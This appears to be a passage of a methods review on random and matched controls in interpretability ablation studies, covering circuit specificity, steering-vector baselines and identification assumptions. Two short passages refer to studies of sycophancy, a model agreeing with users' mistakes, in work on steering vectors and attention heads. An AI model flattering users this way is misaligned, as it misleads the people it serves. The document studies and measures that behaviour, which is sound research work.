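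The measure of damage can favour the tested latents even when the random latents are well matched. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared latents tied to a single token with random latents of similar activation strength at the same positions. Ablating the single-token latents did more damage, even in the quarter of cases with the weakest activations, so activation strength alone does not explain the difference. But the researchers measured damage to the output for the token associated with the tested latent. Nothing connected the random latents to that token, so it is unsurprising that ablating them had almost no effect on it.

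When individual weights are ablated, the random weights should similarly be matched to the selected ones by absolute size, because setting a large weight to zero usually changes more than setting a small one to zero. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared removing 1,000 selected weights with removing 1,000 random ones. It sorted the weights in each matrix into ten bins by absolute size, and drew as many random weights from each bin as the bin contained selected weights.

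### How close should the match be?

A closer match can shrink an effect in a way that is hard to interpret. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that removing one head in Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much damage as removing heads with similarly large activations, but only 1.2 times as much as removing heads whose output matrices had a similar norm (overall size). The output matrix determines how strongly a head's activations affect the residual stream. The ratio of 1.2 is consistent with two explanations. The head may matter only because it writes strongly, as many unrelated heads do, or writing strongly may be part of how it performs its particular function, in which case matching on the norm removed some of the effect under test.

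Stricter matching also leaves more latents without a match. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) compared two groups of SAE latents on an accuracy measure, without ablating them, and paired latents that activate about equally often. When paired latents could differ by up to 20 percentile points in frequency, 86.2% of the first group had a match. With a limit of 5 points, only 55.2% did, so the comparison left out almost half of that group.

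*What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) handled the shortage differently. The researchers tested sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. One control replaced each head in the set with a random head from the same layer. A second control also matched heads on how much attention they paid to the image, by sorting them into fifths and drawing each replacement from the same fifth. When a layer had no heads left in that fifth, the researchers took one from the nearest fifth, so the match is probably loosest in layers where the selected heads are most concentrated.

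Matching on an extra property did not always make the control harder to beat. One set of heads beat all 20 draws matched on layer and attention, but it did not beat all 20 draws matched on layer alone. With so few draws, chance could account for the difference. The researchers retested two other sets against 250 layer-matched draws, which lowered the smallest possible p-value from about 0.05 to 0.004.

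### Controls for "keystone" neurons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, used several controls to test a very large effect. They looked for neurons that were strongly active on four prompts covering general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual problems. They counted each row or column of a weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers. They found 90 such "keystone" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.0072% of the total. Setting them to zero reduced the model's scores on four benchmarks to zero.

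MMLU, one of the benchmarks, has four answer options per question, so random guessing would score about 25%. A score of zero therefore suggests that the model no longer gave usable answers.

| Neurons removed from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | MMLU | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 49.6% |
| Keystone neurons | 0% | 0% |
| Same number, random | 70.6% | 48.6% |
| Same number, random, all from one type of matrix | 70.2–71.8% | 45.0–49.8% |
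| Same number, large weights | 67.6% | 29.5% |
| 14,272 random neurons | 49.7% | 13.0% |
| 144,064 random neurons | 0% | 0% |

The equal-number control is a weak test, because the researchers chose the keystone neurons for their strong activity and most random neurons are much less active. The controls restricted to one type of matrix, such as the one that computes attention queries, were also nearly harmless, so the damage is unlikely to come from ablating an especially important type of matrix.

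Removing neurons with large weights did more harm, especially in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, where the MATH500 score fell from 74.8% to 10.8%. Weight size therefore matters a lot in that model, although removing large-weight neurons did not make it collapse completely. In the last control, Ji and colleagues kept removing more random neurons until the Llama model collapsed too, which took about 1,600 times as many neurons. That ratio gives a more intuitive sense of the effect's size than a p-value would.

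None of these controls matches the neurons' activation strength, the property used to select them. The obvious control would be to ablate other neurons that are almost as active on the same prompts. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the keystone neurons have a special role or removing any equally strong set of signals would break the model.

Ji and colleagues also replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same layer and matrix. The model collapsed again, which shows that the collapse doesn't depend on using zero as the replacement value. The keystone neurons are missing whether they are zeroed or replaced, so this isn't a random control in the usual sense.

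The choice of measure also matters. In Qwen3-8B, removing the keystone neurons reduced all four benchmark scores to zero but raised perplexity on web text only from 15.7 to 19.5, compared with 17.2 when random neurons were removed. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.) By perplexity alone, the keystone neurons would look only moderately important.

### Which components can the random sets include?

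A researcher can draw random sets from the whole model or only from the circuit's complement. Draws from the whole model may include parts of the circuit. If a circuit has 5 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the chance that a random set of 5 avoids all of them is

(139/144) × (138/143) × (137/142) × (136/141) × (135/140) ≈ 0.836,

so about 16% of draws include at least one circuit head. For a circuit of 26 heads, like the one for indirect objects, more than 99% of equal-sized draws overlap with it, and they share 4.7 heads with it on average. With 90 neurons out of 1.2 million, fewer than 1% of draws overlap.

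Overlap between the random sets and the circuit can hide a real effect. Suppose all five heads in a circuit are essential, so that removing any one destroys the behaviour. About 16% of random sets from the whole model will include at least one of these heads and do as much damage as removing the circuit, so the p-value will stay near 0.16 however many sets the researcher draws. Random sets from the circuit's complement avoid this problem because they contain none of its heads. Shi and colleagues found a difference of this kind for the docstring circuit, which did better than random circuits from its complement but not those from the whole model.

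The usual Monte Carlo p-value assumes that the circuit could itself have been one of the random draws, which is impossible if the draws come only from the circuit's complement. The percentile still describes how the circuit compares with the rest of the model. But if the researcher built the circuit from the most damaging components, the complement contains only less damaging ones, so ablating the circuit is almost guaranteed to do more damage than the random ablations.

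Large circuits also leave few other components to draw random controls from. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared two sets of heads with random heads that belonged to neither, and increased the size of each set up to half the heads in the model. If the two sets don't overlap, then once each contains a third of the heads, the remaining third is the only possible control set of that size, so the control is no longer random.

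*Thought Anchors* (2025) ablated up to 512 heads whose attention is concentrated on a few earlier sentences, and matched them with random unselected heads from the same layers. In some late layers, more than half of the heads were selected, so there were too few unselected heads to match them. For those layers, the control used the heads with the least concentrated attention instead. If 60% of a layer's heads are selected, the control must also contain 60%, so at least 20% of the layer's heads are in both sets.

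The same problem affects a study of hybrid models, which combine ordinary attention with methods of moving information between tokens that need less compute. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) tested Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 layers with linear attention, one such method, and 6 with ordinary attention. They removed all the layers of one type and compared the result with removing the same number of randomly chosen layers.

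| Layers removed | Mean accuracy, targeted | Mean accuracy, random | Perplexity, targeted | Mean perplexity, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 linear-attention layers | 20.2% | 19.9% | 268,337 | 1,748,920 |
| 6 full-attention layers | 21.0% | 20.6% | 625 | 41,154 |

The intact model averaged 47.6% accuracy over five benchmarks. Targeted and random removal both reduced this to about 20%, close to what guessing would achieve on several of the benchmarks, so accuracy could hardly have distinguished them. The model has only 6 layers besides its 18 linear-attention layers, so any random set of 18 must include at least 12 linear-attention layers, and the control in that row largely repeats the targeted ablation.

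Perplexity did differ between the conditions, and random removal appeared to do more damage. Borobia and colleagues suggest that removing one type of layer can be less harmful than removing arbitrary layers. For the 6-layer comparison, however, the result comes from one of the five random draws, which included the model's first layer and had a perplexity of 204,370. The other four averaged 350, below the 625 for targeted removal. A random set of 6 layers has a 25% chance of including the first layer, while the targeted set never does, because the first layer uses linear attention. If the random draws had never removed the first layer, the conclusion would probably have been the opposite.

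Ablating random heads sometimes does serious damage even when they are drawn from outside the selected heads. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) classified attention heads by their apparent roles in simple logic problems, such as retrieving a stated fact. They ablated the top heads for each role and, as a control, random heads from the same layers but outside the selected group.

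In the Qwen3 models, ablating the heads in each role had a clearly different effect from ablating control heads. In Qwen3-14B, ablating 64 fact-retrieval heads lowered the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers by 0.74, while ablating control heads raised it by 0.04. Llama-3.1-8B started at only 60.2% accuracy on true-or-false questions when the facts came first. Ablating 8 heads of any role reduced this to about 55%, and ablating more made almost no difference, so there was little room for the scores to differ between roles.

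Mistral-7B lost much of its accuracy when Chen and colleagues ablated either the selected heads or the control heads. They describe the model as globally sensitive, but the control heads might also include important heads that the classification missed. Either way, the damage from ablating the selected heads is not evidence that they have the proposed roles, though it could easily have seemed so without the control ablations. Chen and colleagues still suggest that all four of their models use the same mechanism, but only their other experiments can support that claim for Mistral and Llama.

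### Keeping the perturbation and scrambling its content

Two ablations of the same number of components can change the network's activations by very different amounts. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) shows how much this can matter, using changes to the input instead of ablations. The researchers filtered the alpha rhythm out of brain recordings and measured how much the activity of SAE latents changed in models trained on such recordings. On average, it changed 7.33 times as much as with a sham filter. When they adjusted the two filters to alter the signal equally, the ratio fell to 1.42.

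The answer also depends on how size is defined. When the researchers divided the original responses by the energy each filter removed, the ratio fell to 0.28, which would make the sham filter the more powerful one. Noël's comparison of trained and random latents similarly reversed after normalisation.

In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) avoid the need to find other components of a similar size. They ablate a block, record the change this makes to the residual stream, and then add a scrambled version of the same change at the same place. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process the patches of an image in sequence. If x is a block's output and x̄ is its average over a set of reference images, mean ablation adds the perturbation

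Δ = x̄ − x.

The "shuffled null" adds the same numbers in a different order, so (3, −1, 0, 2) might become (0, 2, 3, −1). The perturbation keeps its length, but its pattern no longer corresponds to what the block computed. The "sign-flip null" keeps each number in its place and reverses some of the signs, so the same numbers might become (3, 1, 0, −2).

The difference in accuracy between the two kinds of run is the content effect. For a block b,

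C_b = 100 × average over images of [correct under the null − correct under the real ablation],

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A positive value means that the real ablation does more damage than a scrambled change of the same size.

Kousar and Zia tested all 50,000 images in a standard validation set, using ten random shuffles for each block. In the smallest model, MambaVision-T, removing a single block lowered accuracy by between 0.08 and 1.13 percentage points, and the shuffled versions lowered it by nearly the same amount. The block with the largest effect lowered accuracy by 1.13 points when ablated and 1.29 when shuffled. Most of its effect therefore seems to come from its position and the size of the perturbation, although it would rank as the model's most important block in a standard analysis. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the content effect was −0.016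 points, with a 90% interval from −0.044 to 0.016.

A null that always had the same effect as the real ablation would be useless, so Kousar and Zia ran the same test on two classifiers without Mamba blocks. The real ablation of a block reduced performance by up to 4.2 points more than its null in DeiT-Small and up to 1.0 point more in Swin-T, so the test can detect content effects.

These models also lose much more accuracy when a block is removed, which leaves room for larger content effects. A block whose removal costs 0.1 points can hardly have a content effect of 1 point. Kousar and Zia therefore also calculated the content effect as a share of the damage:

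R = √[Σ max(C_b² − v_b, 0) / Σ d_b²].

Here d_b is the damage from removing block b, and v_b estimates the random error in C_b, which would inflate C_b² if left uncorrected. R is 0 if the nulls fully reproduce the damage, and 1 if the content effects are as large as the damage.

| Model | Mean damage per block (points) | Blocks where the real ablation was significantly worse | Blocks where the null was significantly worse | R |
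|---|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 1 of 12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| MambaVision-S | 0.21 | 1 of 12 | 1 | 0.42 |
| MambaVision-B | 0.11 | 1 of 15 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 6 of 12 | 2 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 5 of 12 | 2 | 0.91 |

By this measure, MambaVision resembles Swin-T. Its blocks have small content effects mainly because removing any one of them does little damage. Only DeiT-Small has content effects nearly as large as the damage from removing its blocks.

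Shuffling can also make a perturbation unnaturally harsh. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the real ablation caused a drop of 1.4 points and the shuffled version a drop of 10.1, possibly because shuffling moved large values into positions that normally hold small ones. The sign-flip null avoids this, but it is a weaker control because it leaves about half of the values the same as in the real ablation. In MambaVision-T, both nulls led to the same conclusion.

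A single shuffle could be misleading. One shuffle gave the first block of Swin-T a content effect of 1.65 points, but the average over ten shuffles was 0.32. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a similar problem with random attention heads matched by layer. It used one random draw per condition, and a surprising result in Pythia 1B turned out to depend mostly on which heads were drawn.

Ablating all six attention blocks in MambaVision-T together caused a drop of 20.6 points, 7 times the sum of the drops from ablating each one alone. Across the three model sizes, ablating all the blocks of one type caused a drop between 3.7 and 8.4 times the sum. Presumably the remaining blocks can make up for the loss of one block but not for the loss of every block of that type.

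When a group of blocks is ablated together, a good null has to match the alignment of their perturbations as well as their size. Perturbations from different blocks may point in similar directions and add up, and shuffling each block separately destroys this alignment. The null for the six attention blocks lowered performance by 4.2 points with separate shuffles, and by 7.8 points when Kousar and Zia preserved the alignment by using the same shuffle for all the blocks in a stage of the network. The real ablation was still far worse, so these blocks carry important content together. But for most of the neighbouring pairs they tested this way, the aligned null reproduced nearly all of the extra damage.

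Even this null doesn't match the direction of the perturbation. If later layers are especially sensitive to the direction in which a block writes, the extra damage from ablating that block counts as content, regardless of what the block computes.

### Random directions in activation space

Researchers also test single directions by adding a vector to the residual stream or removing one from it. The usual control is a random vector of equal length, with every direction equally likely (an isotropic vector). This is a weak control because activations vary mostly along a few directions. Suppose activations have 100 dimensions, with variance 100 along one and 1 along each of the others. The first dimension accounts for about half of the total variance, but an isotropic vector has on average only 1% of its squared length along it. Most of the random perturbation therefore goes into directions along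 which activations vary little.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, compared several alternatives by perturbing the middle of GPT-2 small on about 2 million tokens and measuring the KL divergence of the output. They generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, where the covariance describes how much the activations vary in each direction and which dimensions vary together. They then used the difference between two artificial activations as the perturbation:

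d = x₁ − x₂.

An earlier baseline subtracted the current activation from an artificial one. Lee and Heimersheim point out that this partly erases the current activation as well as adding something random, so it is a poor comparison for a direction that doesn't erase the activation. The earlier baseline changed the output more than their new one, which in turn changed it more than isotropic vectors did. Using differences between real activations instead of artificial ones had little further effect.

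SAE errors looked fairly ordinary against the better, covariance-matched baseline, although the comparison varied between layers. They had earlier seemed unusually harmful because replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the output much more than moving the activation an equal distance in an isotropic random direction.

All the kinds of SAE latent directions that Lee and Heimersheim tested affected the output more than isotropic vectors did, but only some affected it more than covariance-matched vectors did, depending on the type of SAE and how many latents it uses at once. This stricter baseline may be too close a match for some questions. If activations are sums of meaningful features, the difference between two real activations is a mixture of those features, so the control contains what SAE latents are supposed to capture.

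Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this kind of overlap directly in *SteerCheck*. They studied a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Theirs was meant to make Qwen3-14B less inclined to agree with users' mistakes. They calculated the difference dᵢ between the activations for the two examples in each of 128 pairs, then averaged these differences to get the vector.

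They matched the strength of the vectors by their effect on unrelated prompts instead of by length. For small changes, the KL divergence on those prompts is approximately

κ ≈ ½ c² vᵀFv,

where v is the direction, c is how far the vector moves the activations, and F describes how sensitive the model's output is to each direction. Two vectors of equal length can therefore disturb the model by very different amounts. Luo and colleagues adjusted c for every vector until κ was about 0.1, without looking at the behaviour they wanted to test.

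They compared the steering vector with 320 random vectors from each of three families. Isotropic vectors can point anywhere. "PCA" vectors lie within the eight directions along which the activations vary most. Sign-randomised vectors come from the same 128 pairs as the real one, but with a coin flip to decide whether to add or subtract each difference:

v = (1/n) Σ εᵢ dᵢ, where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 at random.

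The steering vector changed the behaviour score by 4.23. The table also gives each family's cosine similarity with the steering vector (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 the opposite direction).

| Family | 95th percentile of effects | Vectors with a larger effect than the real one | Standard deviation of cosine | Share with cosine of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.014 | 0% |
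| PCA | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.338 | 7.8% |
| Sign-randomised | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.577 | 25.3% |

The average effect of the steering vector passed the test against the first two families (p = 0.009 after correction for three comparisons) but failed against sign-randomised vectors (p = 0.016, with a threshold of 0.01). All four random vectors that beat it had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with the steering vector, so they were nearly copies of it.

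Coin flips might seem enough to remove the original direction. But if all 128 differences were identical, any combination of them would point along the same line, forwards or backwards. The flips would make most combinations shorter, and the adjustment for strength would then scale them back up. Luo and colleagues show that the spread of the cosines is approximately

A = rms(dᵢ · u) / rms(|dᵢ|),

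where u is the direction of the steering vector and rms is the root mean square, a kind of average. A is close to 1 when the individual differences lie mostly along the steering vector. Here it was 0.61, near the measured spread of 0.577. Using more pairs doesn't automatically reduce the overlap, because the number of pairs cancels out of the formula.

The p-value is still valid despite the overlap, provided that the two members of each pair would be interchangeable if the label made no difference. But the steering vector was compared with a group that included many vectors much like it, so its failure to stand out is weak evidence that its effect is unrelated to the intended behaviour.

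Beating isotropic vectors is also limited evidence. They produced 26.5% of the steering vector's effect on average, even though they were almost at right angles to it. Vectors from the other two families whose cosine with the steering vector was about 0.3 produced 73%. The steering vector can therefore easily beat isotropic vectors without being the only direction, or even an unusual one, that changes the behaviour. Luo and colleagues recommend reporting the cosines alongside the p-value, which takes no further runs of the model.

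## Does beating random ablations show that a circuit belongs to its task?

Some components matter to almost every task, like the first MLP block of GPT-2 small or the two "universal" heads that Bair and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B. Removing such a component does far more damage to any one of those tasks than removing random components.

The comparison would therefore support one paper's claim that the component finds names and another's claim that it carries digits. To show that a circuit belongs to its task, a researcher also has to measure the circuit's specificity, meaning how much more ablating it harms performance on that task than on others.

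### Circuits for six tasks

Li and Subramani measured specificity on six tasks: two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and the easy and hard parts of ARC, a set of school science questions. They used five models with up to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families.

They found circuits with two methods that estimate importance from gradients, EAP-IG (a form of integrated gradients) and RelP. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they kept the top 10% of components. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half of the examples. They did this once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with MLP neurons. They then set each circuit's components to zero and measured accuracy on 200 held-out examples.

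The control was a random set from outside the circuit with the same number of components and the same mix of types. Their necessity score is

necessity = [accuracy without the control − accuracy without the circuit] / accuracy of the intact model.

For specificity, let D(A, B) be the number of points by which accuracy on task A falls when the researcher removes task B's circuit. Then

specificity gap for A = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other five tasks B.

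A circuit can beat a random ablation by a wide margin and still matter little more to its own task than other tasks' circuits do. Suppose a model gets 90% on addition, 80% with the random control removed and 30% with the addition circuit removed. Necessity is then (80 − 30) / 90 = 0.56. If removing another task's circuit leaves an average of 32% on addition, the addition circuit's removal lowers accuracy by only 60 − 58 = 2 points more than the average removal of another task's circuit.

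The real results for heads and MLP blocks were much like this example. The table's last column gives the median share of an example's own circuit that the task circuit covers.

| Components | Method | Mean necessity | Specificity gap (points) | Gap with mean ablation | Share of each example's circuit covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 88.6% |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 0.11 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 78.4% |
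| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 0.49 | 29.4 | 36.1 | 3.9% |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 0.50 | 26.8 | 30.7 | 4.5% |

Removing circuits of heads and blocks did more damage than the control on every task except true-or-false logic, where some of the models were barely better than guessing even before ablation. But removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. For RelP, the difference between the two was 5.4 points, almost entirely because of the two Gemma models, where it was about 13 points. In the other three models it was between −1.0 and 1.1.

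Neuron circuits were much more specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. A neuron circuit for addition therefore describes only a small part of what the model uses on any one sum. Removing the neuron circuit for indirect objects left accuracy on that task unchanged, so that circuit also failed the basic test.

The neuron circuits differ greatly in size, which could distort the gap. In Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG found a circuit of about 6,900 neurons for the colour questions and one of about 170 for the hard ARC questions. Removing 6,900 neurons might do more damage than removing a few hundred, whatever those neurons do. But size can't explain the result for ARC. Removing each ARC circuit lowered accuracy on its own task by more than half, while removing the other tasks' circuits lowered it by about 30%, even though those circuits were on average 15 times as large as the one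 for the hard questions.

The control for the larger components has a more serious problem. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and its EAP-IG circuit for addition contains 24 of them. Only two remain for a control that should also contain 24, so the control can't match the circuit by component type. The circuit's necessity score may therefore partly reflect the difference between removing MLP blocks and removing attention heads. Removing nearly every MLP block probably also breaks most of the model. If accuracy is close to zero, no circuit can do much more damage than another, and the specificity gap will be small whatever the components do.

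### Shared and exclusive parts

The circuits for different tasks have similar effects largely because they contain the same components. Li and Subramani measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of components two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. EAP-IG circuits of heads and blocks for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, and in one Gemma model the circuits for true-or-false logic and indirect objects were identical. Neuron circuits overlapped by at most 0.19, except those for the two halves of ARC, which overlapped by 0.35 to 0.56.

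Changing the method changed the circuit more than changing the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, less than half the overlap between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text. The other two attended to the parts of the prompt that mattered, such as digits in a sum, names in a sentence or the labels of multiple-choice answers.

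A circuit might still contain some components specific to its task alongside the common ones. To look for them, Li and Subramani used stricter circuits, made up only of components that appeared in every example. They took pairs of tasks and separated the components in both circuits from those in only one. Ablating the shared components did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the exclusive components usually harmed other tasks at least as much as their own, and for three of the six tasks it did little more damage than a random control.

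Ablating the components exclusive to addition, by contrast, removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% of the accuracy on the other tasks. This suggests that the method can detect a task-specific set of heads and blocks when there is one. It also means that removing so many shared MLP blocks at once does not fully explain the low specificity on the other tasks.

Mean ablation led to the same conclusions, as the table shows. Across pairs of tasks, the accuracy drops from the two kinds of ablation were strongly correlated (r = 0.97 for heads and blocks, and at least 0.80 for neurons).

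In Gemma 2 2B, circuits of SAE latents were about as specific as neuron circuits and had about a tenth as many units, but they were only slightly more consistent across examples. The indirect object task shows why a circuit built from recurring parts can miss the mechanism. Ablating the 256 latents that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%, while ablating each example's own top latents lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12–20 nats. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents represent the sentence template and that the latents that pick out "Mary" change with the sentence. However, the second ablation also removed many more latents, which may explain some of its greater effect.

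### Other tasks' circuits as controls

Other tasks' circuits are better controls. They were found by the same method, so they also tend to contain components with large effects, which random sets mostly lack. If removing the addition circuit harms indirect object identification as much as removing the indirect object circuit does, the harm does not show that the indirect object circuit has a special connection to names.

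A researcher can make the comparison in two directions. Li and Subramani hold the task fixed and change the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* holds the circuit fixed and changes the task. Its "net" score is

net = min(1, K) − average over other tasks j of max(0, Kⱼ),

where K is the damage from removing the circuit on its own task, as a share of the damage from removing every candidate component, and Kⱼ is the same quantity on task j. The zero in the second term prevents an improvement on one task from cancelling damage to another.

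These comparisons can disagree. In the invented results below, each number is the drop in accuracy on one task after removing one circuit.

| Circuit removed | Names | Addition | Colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| Addition | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| Colours | 60 | 10 | 40 |

Names is a fragile task. Ablating any of the circuits lowers its score by 60 points, so the names circuit has a specificity gap of zero when the researcher compares circuits on that task. The names circuit still looks specific when the researcher compares tasks, because ablating it lowers the other tasks' scores by only 10 points. Comparing circuits can cause the opposite error, since a circuit whose ablation wrecks every task will have a large gap if ablating the other circuits has mild effects. The full table of circuits and tasks reveals both errors. Huang's comparison of copying with addition, which used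 random heads as a baseline, also allows for one task being more fragile.

Scores for damage and specificity can rank methods very differently. *Slaying the Hydra* compared several ways of ranking heads on five tasks. In Qwen3-1.7B, one version of EAP-IG matched the best methods on four of the five tasks at finding heads whose removal destroyed the target task. On three tasks, though, its net score was negative, meaning that removing the heads damaged the other tasks more, on average, than the target task. It often ranked the same heads near the top for different tasks, with an average overlap of 0.28, compared with 0.12 for ranking heads by ablating them one at a time.

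In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy, the head whose removal changed the output most in one layer had a specificity ratio of about 0.3, while two others in that layer had ratios of roughly 8 to 12. Someone choosing the head with the largest effect would have picked a general one.

Some circuits do pass. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing four of the 16 heads in a model's first layer cut accuracy on a test task from 98% to 40%, while removing four matched heads had no effect. The model's general language-modelling loss rose from 3.47 to 3.57 without the four heads, to 3.51 without the matched ones, and to 4.10 without all 16. Removing the four heads did slightly more general damage than removing the matched ones, but the difference was very small compared with the damage to the task.

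Specificity can also vary between circuits found by the same method in the same model. *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that ablating components for facts about countries left accuracy on other tasks at or near 100% in most cases. Ablating components for changing the form of a verb lowered accuracy on every task, in some cases to between 62% and 73%.

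### When tasks should share components

A correct explanation can have low specificity. The two halves of ARC ask the same kind of question, so a correct circuit for the easy half should also matter for the hard half, and that overlap shouldn't count against it. Li and Subramani accept that models may develop operations they reuse for many purposes, such as looking up an earlier part of the prompt, and that this reuse may help them handle new tasks. On this view, the shared components are worth studying in their own right.

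Two circuits may share a component only because every task needs it, though earlier researchers often took shared components as evidence that two tasks use the same algorithm. In GPT-2 Medium, for example, the circuit for indirect objects shares 78% of its heads with a circuit for questions about coloured objects. A common algorithm is plausible there, since both tasks involve picking one item from several in the prompt. But Li and Subramani also found substantial overlap between addition and science questions, where a common algorithm is much less likely.

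The choice of comparison tasks therefore matters as much as the choice of random components does in an ordinary control. A correct circuit can look unspecific if the comparison tasks are very similar to its own, and the test is easy to pass if they are very different. In *Gotta Catch them all*, the two heads with ratios of 8 to 12 were about equally active in all three forms of sycophancy studied. They look specific to sycophancy in general, but they would fail a test of whether they belong to one form of it.

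A more detailed explanation makes the choice easier because it predicts which other tasks the ablation should harm. Wang and colleagues' account of indirect objects includes heads that detect repeated names. Removing them should harm other tasks that depend on spotting a repetition, but leave addition mostly unaffected. If researchers write down such predictions before running the ablations, shared damage can count in favour of the explanation. A bare list of heads makes no such prediction, so researchers can't tell whether damage to a second task is a problem.

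### Seventy-five circuits for one task

In Li and Subramani's experiments, largely the same circuit served several tasks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* instead reports that many different circuits for a single task all beat random ones. The task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the prompt, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should produce "D". The researchers sorted words into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a fifth condition that mixed the bands. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

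The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band had an average overlap of 0.385, and two from different bands had 0.366. Circuits for rare words were also usually larger. These differences alone do not show that the models have separate mechanisms for rare and common words.

The researchers compared each of the 75 circuits with 100 random sets of the same number of edges. Every circuit beat all 100 of its random sets, so each would have the lowest possible p-value, 1 / 101. The comparison therefore could not distinguish between the circuits, or show whether they represented one mechanism or several. Knock-out tests could not distinguish between them either, because removing any of the 75 reduced accuracy to less than half a percent.

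This baseline was also easy to beat. The researchers drew edges from anywhere in the network without requiring them to connect, so many random sets may have had few working routes from input to output. Shi and colleagues set a harder test by building their random circuits from complete paths. But beating a harder baseline would still only show that each circuit is unusually good at the task, and all 75 might well beat it.

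The researchers tested each circuit on the other bands. They started with the edges that appeared in all five conditions, then added the edges found in only one band. The improvement on other bands was 81–97% of the improvement on the edges' own band, whereas edges specialized for rare words should have helped much more with rare words than with common ones. In the four larger models, edges shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the accuracy that the full circuits added.

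They also replaced the residual stream at the last token with the one from another prompt. The larger models then gave the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same whether or not the two prompts came from the same band.

To check that these tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A token at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy from the prompt or answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, direct ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recalling the table depended on MLP blocks. The circuits for the two rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

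The researchers conclude that the circuits for different bands carry out the same computation, and that differences in structure alone are not evidence of different mechanisms. Their search removes edges one at a time, so when several routes can do the same job, small differences in the data may decide which one survives. They take this as evidence that a search can return many equally good circuits, but they do not claim to have shown that the model contains several independent routes. Showing that would require ablating several circuits together.

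The evidence for a single mechanism has limits. Edges still helped their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage disappeared with zero ablation, but the larger models were then close to guessing, so there was little left to measure. The researchers did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component, and they describe their main result as "no reliable evidence" of different computations. Circuits also transferred well between bands in a smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, although the circuits for rare words were not consistently larger there.

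### Stating the assumptions behind a causal claim

A circuit can therefore pass the usual tests without being specific to its task or being the only circuit that explains it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that papers should address such gaps by stating their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to imply the causal claim. The practice comes from econometrics, where a researcher who claims that a policy raised wages is expected to say what would have to be true for the data to show it.

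Lin and Liu list three such assumptions for a claim about a circuit. The circuit must include every route by which the model produces the behaviour. Replacing activations must not switch on a route that the model doesn't normally use. The measure, such as the logit difference, must capture the behaviour. They note that a high faithfulness score doesn't establish any of these.

A researcher who concludes that a circuit finds names because it beats random components assumes that the circuit isn't merely important to every task. Few papers state this assumption. Comparing the circuit with circuits for other tasks would test it.

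Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether they are making a causal claim and name the strategy that supports it. The main text should list the assumptions, test at least one of them or say what result would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu read ten well-known papers to see how far current practice falls short. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without distinguishing the score from the claim, and three more did so in part. Lin and Liu chose the papers by hand and only one person classified them, so they do not present the counts as an estimate for the whole field.

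A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no section on assumptions. This result means very little, because the two people who classified the papers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, and such a section would be in the main text. They also often disagreed. Either 19 or 26 papers used a score in place of an assumption, depending on how the disagreements were settled.

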